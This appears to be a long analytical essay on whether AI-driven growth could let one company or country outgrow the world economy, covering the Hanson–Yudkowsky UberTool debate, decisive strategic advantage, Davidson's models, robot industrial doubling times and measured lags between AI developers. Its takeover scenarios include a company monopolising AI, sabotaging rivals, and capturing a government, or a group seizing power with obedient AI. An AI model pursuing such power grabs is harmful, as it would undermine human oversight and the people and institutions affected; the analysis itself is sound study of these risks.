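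The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. Many AI researchers, by contrast, work in a field where a new tool can reach every colleague within days and a computer can often check the result. That experience is a good guide to how fast AI might speed up software research, but a poor guide to how fast it might speed up building power stations or treating patients.

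The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. This is close to what growth theory predicts if the tasks AI can't do remain a severe constraint. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of roughly a fifth from unlimited free cognitive labor when other inputs are hard to replace.

However, the rapid scenario also includes robots that can do much of the world's physical work. Under the same formula, a gain of only 25 percent would mean that AI had effectively taken over less than half of all tasks by cost, even 20 years after it surpassed people at most of them. This could happen if laws, customers or a shortage of robots keep AI out of most workplaces. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth in that scenario has to assume that those barriers will last for two decades, while an AI researcher who expects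 30 percent has to assume that nearly all of them will fall.

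## How one project could outgrow the rest of the world

If the barriers to using AI fell sooner for one company or country than for everyone else, explosive growth could also change who owns the world's output. The same head start produces a larger lead when everything grows faster, and under some conditions a larger economy also grows faster than a smaller one. Either effect could give a single project most of the world economy, unless its rivals combined against it or copied it.

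### Hanson's UberTool

At the start of the 2008 debate, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, as a better lathe helps make a better drill and vice versa. UberTool plans to spend millions on round after round of improvements. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main advances to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

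Hanson saw several reasons for doubt. Bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and he counted at most three in history that had substantially changed world growth. Engelbart's team, the closest real case he knew of, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson also listed conditions that keep the best competitor from getting far ahead. Firms need inputs from one another, so suppliers share in the winner's gains. Information also leaks out, and competitors who share technical standards can use it more easily. He thought leaks were the main reason that neither farming nor industry had ended with one winner.

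Suppose UberTool's own tools account for a tenth of its costs and it buys everything else. If it doubles the efficiency of those tools, its total costs fall by only 5 percent. To cut costs much further, it needs better steel, electronics and power from other firms, which can sell the same goods to its competitors. If it keeps its best tools secret, it also gives up the revenue from selling them.

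Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI that finds a better way to think can use it at once, without selling the improvement or waiting for a supplier, so the whole loop can stay inside one project. Yudkowsky thought recursivity and the advantage each win gives in the next contest explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had, especially if they saw themselves as racing for a single prize. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

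AI companies today partly fit both accounts. They can keep a better training method secret and adopt it as soon as they find it, but they buy chips from suppliers that also serve their rivals, and they earn money by selling access to their models. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore stronger for algorithms than for the factories and power plants that a project would need to outgrow the world economy.

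### What a head start is worth

A project can have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without using it to dominate the world. The chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020) says that a lead of months in developing strong superintelligence may be enough to stop every competitor. This depends on how long takeoff lasts. A project three months ahead would finish before its rival starts if going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a week, but it would be barely ahead if that takes 30 years. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

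If the leader and the follower grow along the same path, with the leader *L* months ahead and output doubling every *D* months, the leader's output is 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times the follower's.

| Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the world economy now) | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |
| 4 years | 1.09 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
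| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 17 million times |

A six-month lead therefore matters little at today's growth rates. If output doubles every year, the leader produces 1.4 times as much as a follower six months behind, and if output doubles every month, it produces 64 times as much. The last figure assumes that the lead is still six months after growth has accelerated. If the lead shrinks to two weeks as the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the leader still produces only 1.4 times as much.

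The leader's starting size matters too. In the discussion of Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers considered how much more productive a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave it with a modest share of world output. It would produce $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of what the world produces now. However, he said that if AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable activity, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely, because it required an abrupt change that others had failed to anticipate.

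A huge economic advantage may not be enough to dominate the world. One reader in the same discussion suggested that the United States could have conquered the world with its first atomic bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Today, nuclear weapons let a country with a small economy deter a much richer one. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a project that outgrew everyone else would also need a way to defeat those weapons or make them irrelevant.

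### Dominance after a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such a lead even in a slow takeoff, with many projects advancing at once. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, and gave at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world.

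Kokotajlo claimed that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If change comes 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as 30 years was then. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes a similar point about military technology using the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and superior technology did not win the Vietnam War for the United States.

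Kokotajlo also argued that the leader doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose other researchers publish 90 ideas a year and the leading project finds ten that it keeps secret. The leader then has 100 new ideas, while each rival has at most the 90 published ones plus its own secrets. If the leader keeps more secrets than any rival, its lead in ideas grows.

He later found a mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival can find 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

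Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. If each car relies on its own engine, the gap stays at three seconds as they accelerate, and the distance between them grows. If 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents published research. A six-month lead can therefore become a 64-fold advantage only if the leader makes most of the important progress itself. Grace observes that the rest of the world supplies most of the progress before Bostrom's crossover, which suggests that leads would tend to shrink during that period.

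Kokotajlo conceded that his original argument was wrong, but still thought one project was probably more likely to dominate in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to dominate. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for instance by using AI to lobby.

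### Why a larger economy might pull away

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, argues that a country could also outgrow the others without a war if growth becomes superexponential. Two economies that don't trade or share technology might produce 60 and 40 units a year. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, such as 3 percent a year, the larger one always has 60 percent of their combined output.

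Now suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its own size, as in Kremer's model of population. Output after *t* years is then:

*Y* = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is initial output and *k* is how strongly size raises growth. When *k* is 0.0005, the larger economy initially grows 3 percent a year and the smaller one 2 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Annual growth rate of the larger economy at that moment |
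|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent | 3 percent |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent | 30 percent |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent | 300 percent |

Most of the change in shares comes in the last few years, so for two decades the figures would look like an ordinary difference in growth rates. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output soon after year 33, and the smaller economy follows the same path about 17 years behind. At first, this lead makes the larger economy only 50 percent larger, but once output doubles every few months, 17 years amounts to dozens of doublings. Davidson gives a version of the argument that doesn't need infinite output. At 3 percent growth, an economy 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead. If both eventually double every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader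 is 128 times as large.

One project can outgrow the rest of the world this way only if growth keeps accelerating. If machines did all the work but technology didn't improve, each economy would grow at a constant rate that didn't depend on its size, and shares would stay the same. The acceleration also has to last long enough. If the larger economy in the table reached a natural limit at 6,000 units, the smaller one would catch up 17 years later unless someone stopped it.

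### Trade, missing inputs, copying and precedent

Real countries trade and share ideas, which makes them grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it isolated itself while everyone else kept trading, its share would fall from 25 percent to 10 percent within 20 years under the same formula. Isolation can therefore help a country only if it produces more than half of world output.

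Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, about as much as Britain's share grew between 1500 and 1900, it would produce about 72 percent of the world total. An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would start with 50.5 percent by his figures, but it would fall below half without Australia, which contributes 1.5 points.

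No country can make everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States could not replace them quickly. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent. If its output then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. If its output doubled every month, it would take about seven weeks.

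This reply assumes that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to two thirds, the leader's share of world output would drop from 60 to 43 percent, and the others would start to outgrow it. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, in which the leader accepts somewhat slower growth while it learns to make what it used to import. Being able to leave might also let the leader demand better terms of trade.

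Davidson is most convinced by the objection that others can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can buy the product, take it apart or hire people who worked on it. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, made it easier for others to build similar models. Copying is also why the size of a country's economy has only a small effect on its technology today. For example, Switzerland's economy is a small fraction of the size of America's, but its factories aren't decades behind.

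Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. An American AI company could earn money by showing workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer at first.

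Fast growth makes copying less effective, however. Suppose it takes a year to buy a new robot, work out how it was made and build a factory for it. A leader whose output doubles every year will have doubled once by then, but one whose output doubles every month will have grown 4,096-fold, and the copied robot will probably be obsolete. Followers could copy much faster if their own AI were nearly as good as the leader's, so copying protects them best when the gap in AI is small or when the leader sells them its best systems.

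A last objection is that people may refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that some of its members could later outgrow the others. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer is convincing for a single country, but it doesn't apply to an alliance of independent states.

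Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the effort would most likely come from an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try this, using obedient AI to run the government and block trade. His case is much stronger for an alliance outgrowing the countries it excludes than for one country outgrowing all the others, because an alliance can keep most of the trade it needs.

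### How fast factories and robots could multiply

All these calculations depend on how fast an automated economy could grow. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates this from official American tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, machines need steel, and factories need machines and concrete. The paper uses the tables to calculate how quickly the whole system could produce a second copy of itself if robots and computers replaced all workers. It assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, so a robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

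| How intensively the economy uses its equipment | Doubling time if it reinvests all output | Doubling time if people consume part of it |
|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

These figures allow for construction delays, poorer ores and a more expensive energy supply. They apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than today's. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that before an economy reached that mix, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. During the first four-year doubling, however, the same head start would mean only about 1.4 times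 the production.

The estimate could be too high if shortages of a few specialized products limit overall growth. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion* suggested advanced chips as an example, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips make up only a small part of the capital required, though the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. But chips' small share of costs doesn't rule them out as a bottleneck, because a shortage of even an inexpensive part can limit production.

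The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total capacity installed. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in the total number ever produced would cut their cost by more than 97 percent. They think industrial output could eventually double every few years or even every few months.

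An economy would need much more than cheap robots to double every month. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is very fast for a plant of that size, but an economy that doubled every month would grow about 46-fold in that time. Builders would have to finish factories in weeks, or the economy would have to rely on small machines that could copy themselves without large factories.

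### One company against everyone else

Davidson considers companies separately because they start with far fewer resources than countries. A company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, pull ahead by rapidly improving its algorithms, and use its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favorable regulation or sabotage its rivals. With that monopoly, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labor, because AI would by then do far more thinking than people.

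The company would still lack machines, buildings and power plants. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it would need centuries to buy a majority of this capital. It would instead have to start with a small stock of capital that could reproduce itself. If it began with $1 trillion, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. Davidson assumes the company has nine months before a rival catches up, so its capital would have to double every month.

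This calculation assumes everyone else's capital stays constant. That is reasonable over nine months at today's growth rates, but if the company sells AI to its customers, their capital could grow quickly too. The table shows how long the company would need to overtake the rest of the world.

| The company's capital doubles every | If everyone else's stays constant | If everyone else's doubles every two years | If everyone else's doubles every year |
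|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 8.6 months | 9.0 months | 9.4 months |
| 3 months | 26 months | 30 months | 35 months |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 8.6 years |
| Year | 8.6 years | 17 years | Never |

If the company doubled in size every month, growth elsewhere would hardly matter. Davidson's own estimate of the doubling time just after AI can do all human work is a year. At that rate, the company would need to keep its monopoly for most of a decade even if nobody else grew. The doubling time could also fall along the way. If each doubling took 80 percent as long as the last, the company could complete nine doublings in nine months even if the first took about two months.

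Dollar values are an imperfect measure because the price of machines would collapse as robots made more of them. A company could own most of the world's useful industrial capacity while houses and old office buildings still made up much of the $400 trillion. So it might need less than half of the world's capital, by dollar value, to outproduce everyone else.

Davidson at first doubted that capital could double fast enough. He later added that the calculation should use the AI available just after a software intelligence explosion, rather than the first AI to match people. That AI would be much more capable and could design machines that reproduce faster, so he now finds the scenario more plausible. The scenario now depends more on whether such an explosion happens, how far it goes and whether the company stays ahead throughout.

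A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors, while a government would have to control thousands of firms. But Hanson's point about suppliers applies strongly, since a firm such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the next AI company. Working around such suppliers would take time the leader can't spare.

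Governments are probably the greater obstacle. Factories that can make robots can also make weapons, so a government would have strong reasons to intervene. Christiano thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's. The company could fight in court, lobby and make officials dependent on its services, but growing quickly would help it most. After five monthly doublings, it would own $32 trillion of capital, about 7 percent of the world's total, and officials might still see it as just a very large company. It would own more than everyone else combined less than four months later.

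### Resources in space

A lead gained this way might be temporary, because growth on Earth would eventually reach physical limits and others could catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could keep its lead by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured most of the rest could double its energy supply about 30 more times.

Claiming these resources wouldn't necessarily make the leader more dominant. If a country with 60 percent of world output claimed 60 percent of the solar system's energy, its share would stay the same. With 90 percent of both, its share would also stay the same, but the others could never catch up, even if they copied all its technology. The leader's share would rise only if being first let it claim a larger share of the resources than it already had of output. That could happen if taking and defending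 a resource cost much less than the resource was worth, which is a condition on Hanson's 2008 list. Nobody knows whether that would be true in space, where a rival with even a small fleet might be able to destroy equipment that is expensive to protect.

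## Evidence on leads, copying and market concentration

How far one project could pull ahead depends largely on how quickly others can copy it. The Industrial Revolution is the best historical test, because one country started it and tried to keep its methods to itself. Britain had a head start of decades but always produced less than a tenth of world output.

### Britain and its followers

By Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output rose from about 3 percent in 1700 to 5 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870, and later fell. Its share of world manufacturing rose much more, from about 2 percent in 1750 to 23 percent in 1880, according to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. But most people in the world still worked on farms, so Britain could dominate the new industries while producing only a small part of the world's total output.

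Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but neither rule worked well. In 1789, Samuel Slater left the English cotton industry for the United States, having memorized machine designs, and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island. By 1913, the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's.

Countries that industrialized later could adopt methods that already worked, so they often grew faster than Britain ever had. The table uses Maddison's estimates of income per person.

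| Country | Period | Income relative to the United States at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 20 percent | 69 percent |
| South Korea | 1960–2008 | 11 percent | 63 percent |
| China | 1978–2008 | 5 percent | 22 percent |

South Korea and China began this rapid growth more than a century after Britain industrialized, and many countries have never caught up. According to the economics blog ChatGDP, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The blog cites a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that new technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how heavily countries use them has widened. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* discusses whether AI could separate countries in the same way.

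In ChatGDP's main scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and poor ones follow ten years behind. The delay leaves average income in the developing world at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. This result depends on robots being able to do most physical work. If they can't, poor countries could specialize in that work.

However, a leader's dominance depends on its fastest followers, not the average country. The United States and Germany ended Britain's industrial lead even though most of the world remained far behind.

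No single company seems to have produced even 1 percent of world output. In 1955, General Motors' sales equaled about 3 percent of American output, or a little under 1 percent of the world's, but much of that was the value of steel and parts bought from other firms. Saudi Aramco earned about $300 billion before taxes in 2022, roughly 0.3 percent of gross world product. The East India Company controlled far more, since by 1820 it dominated most of India, which produced about a sixth of world output. But it gained that control through war and treaties, and Indian farmers and weavers still produced nearly all of the output.

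### How many months separate AI developers

Leads in AI are much shorter than Britain's was. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the date a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high and the open-weight model's release. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 days for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

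Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several comparisons, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Who is behind the best public models | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
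| Open-weight models | October 2025 | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models, on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |

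These figures show no lasting trend, and part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because a lag grows by a day every day until the next release. The gap will therefore look small just after a Chinese release. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated after that model's launch in July 2026 that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index at the time but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends comparing smooth curves fitted to many releases, which reduces the effect of timing.

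The choice of test matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI included tests that developers could not see in advance, and on its full set V4 Pro matched a model about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 percent against 78 on a private test of translating programs between languages.

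Benchmark scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, which is a reason to distrust the most optimistic reports about Chinese progress. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the American lead fell from 15 percent to 3 percent within a year. The 3 percent is the difference between scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark, and a difference of that size could represent a short lead or a long one.

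The top American companies are so close that their order depends on the test. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in November 2026 they were nearly tied at about 62 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, unless Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was run at its most expensive setting. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports a ranking from the same month based on people's votes on anonymous answers. Google led with 1,527 points, ahead of Meta with 1,511 and Anthropic with 1,506, while the best Chinese model had 1,488 and ranked 22nd. The 39-point gap between Google and the Chinese model means that people would prefer Google's answer about 56 percent of the time. These votes measure what people like, and many voters may not notice a difference in research ability.

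Davidson's scenario for a dominant company assumed that the company would have nine months before a rival caught up. The public record suggests it would have less time, especially since the nearest rival is another American company rather than a Chinese one.

### How followers catch up

Rivals can copy most easily from what a developer publishes. They can learn from a paper or product announcement that a method works, and they can run and modify an open-weight model. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so a rival can use such a model without learning exactly how to build the next one.

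Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that such cases are unrepresentative. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments. However, China doesn't depend on people returning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* reports that Chinese organizations employ about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32 percent.

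Another method is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, though several leading Chinese companies deny it. American companies have responded by blocking suspicious customers and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Distillation works only on models that rivals can access, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use is much better protected.

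A thief who stole a model's weights would get its full ability at once, without paying to train it. The thief would still need chips to run many copies and an understanding of the training methods to produce a successor. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney describe unreleased models as both a great American advantage and a neglected vulnerability. Keeping a model unreleased prevents rivals from learning from it through ordinary use, but it also makes the model more valuable to steal.

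American export rules are meant to slow all of these channels by limiting access to advanced chips. Chinese developers got around the rules by renting chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed its releases after the United States tightened its controls on these rentals in 2026. The article estimates that the gap could grow from between three and six months to nine months if defenses against distillation also hold.

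That is a projection, and Chinese companies are adapting. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by Huawei. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes recent Chinese gains partly to this kind of work with domestic hardware and questions whether the export rules are useful. Qian thinks advanced chips and memory remain the main constraint, and that China's abundant electricity can't make up for a lack of them. The rules have probably slowed Chinese developers, but we can't tell by how much from the measured gaps alone, because nobody knows what the gaps would have been without the rules.

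### What companies keep to themselves

All the figures on gaps compare public models, and companies often have better ones they haven't released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, the model that had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad was still months from release.

Suppose a leading company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower releases its models after one month. If the follower's public models are three months behind, its technology is six months behind. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the true gap is smaller than the public one. The leader can widen the public gap without making any technical progress by releasing a finished model early, or narrow it by holding one back for safety testing.

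This matters most for takeoff because companies use their internal models to help with research. A company's public models could stay level with its rivals' while the tools its researchers use moved far ahead.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total. Their share is rising because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

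Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google's share alone is about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from such companies. This weakens their chances of becoming dominant, because a cloud company could charge more or favor its own projects if a customer began to pull far ahead. Google, for example, rents chips to other developers while building competing models.

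A company that uses an eighth of the world's computing power can increase its share at most eightfold. After that, it can grow only as fast as factories make new chips.

### Revenue, value added and market value

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. That is what the company would take in over a year if sales stayed at their current level. It equals about 0.05 percent of gross world product, now roughly $120 trillion.

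Revenue overstates a company's share of world output because gross world product counts only value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. If an AI company earns $100 from a customer and pays $60 of it to a cloud provider, its value added is $40. Adding the two companies' revenues would give $160 of output, although the customer received only $100 worth.

Even revenue figures aren't always comparable. When a cloud company sells access to an Anthropic model for $100, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 for the same kind of sale, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

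To reach 10 percent of gross world product, a company would need value added of about $12 trillion a year, a larger share than Britain had at its peak. If half of Anthropic's revenue is value added, it would need revenue of $24 trillion, or 369 times as much as in August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, the increase would take:

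ln 369 / ln 3 = 5.4 years

Anthropic would therefore reach 10 percent around the beginning of 2032. Growth in the rest of the economy would delay this by a few months.

This extrapolation is unsafe because it assumes that growth will stay constant while revenue increases hundreds of times over. If growth instead halved each year, from 200 percent in the first year to 100, 50, 25 and so on, revenue would match the constant-growth path in the first year but eventually level off at about $930 billion, less than 1 percent of gross world product. Constant growth would also require far more chips, or far more revenue from each chip, and customers who could pay trillions of dollars a year. But if AI started to accelerate its own development, even a forecast of revenue tripling each year could be too low.

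Competition makes constant growth less likely. On September 1, 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading proprietary model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 percent as much. When a slightly weaker model is that cheap, a leader can charge extra only for the difference in performance. Most of the value of AI then goes to its users, wherever they are. According to the Council on Foreign Relations chapter, the United States ranked only 24th in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

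Market value is a poor measure of a company's output because it is the price of a claim on all of the company's future profits, while output is what the company produces in one year. The Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. That equals 1.5 percent of a year's world output, but the company produces far less.

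Anthropic's valuation is also weak evidence of whether investors expect it to dominate. A company that produced $12 trillion a year and kept a quarter of it as profit might be worth $60 trillion, at 20 times annual profit. If we ignore how long investors would have to wait, a 3 percent chance of that outcome would justify Anthropic's entire valuation. But investors could also justify it if they expected Anthropic to become an ordinary, very profitable software company.

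### Whether self-improvement would widen the gaps

Even a steady lag matters more when progress is faster, but it is harder to tell whether the lag would grow once AI does more of the research.

Some evidence suggests that one project would not pull far enough ahead of its rivals to outgrow the world economy. Open-weight models have stayed within about half a year of the best public models since 2024, even as AI went from giving researchers little help to giving them a great deal. Followers benefit from AI tools too, since they can use both their own models and those that leaders sell. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. In METR's recent data, however, the doubling time for leading models is about four months,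 which would leave the gap almost unchanged.

If Anthropic had been level with its rivals in October 2025 and then progressed at the pace METR measured, 1.9 times as fast as before, while they kept to the old pace, a year later it would have been ahead by about 11 months of progress at the old rate. Its public models are not that far ahead. Its rivals may also have accelerated, Anthropic may have started behind, or its lead may be in unreleased models. The first two explanations suggest that AI's help with research has not yet separated the leading companies, while the third would mean that it has.

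The main reason to expect wider gaps is that chips would increasingly replace people as the source of research labor. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and still produced competitive models, so a small group of talented people can make up for some disadvantages. But if most research came from copies of AI, a company with a tenth of a rival's chips would have roughly a tenth of its researchers, and they would be weaker if the company's best model was also behind. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic staff estimated that AI's speedup of their coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times within seven months. If even part of this increase is real, a few months' difference in access to the best model could matter much more than it did in 2024.

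The leaders' defenses are also getting stronger. If they stopped selling their best models, followers would lose a research tool and a source of training data. But the leaders need the revenue to pay for chips, so a project would have to be confident of its lead before giving up those sales.

History can't settle whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals, because people did the research in every earlier case. Public benchmarks can't settle it either, because the relevant gap is between companies' internal models. Measuring that gap would require giving the same tests to several companies' internal models at the same time, and METR's detailed assessment covered only Anthropic.
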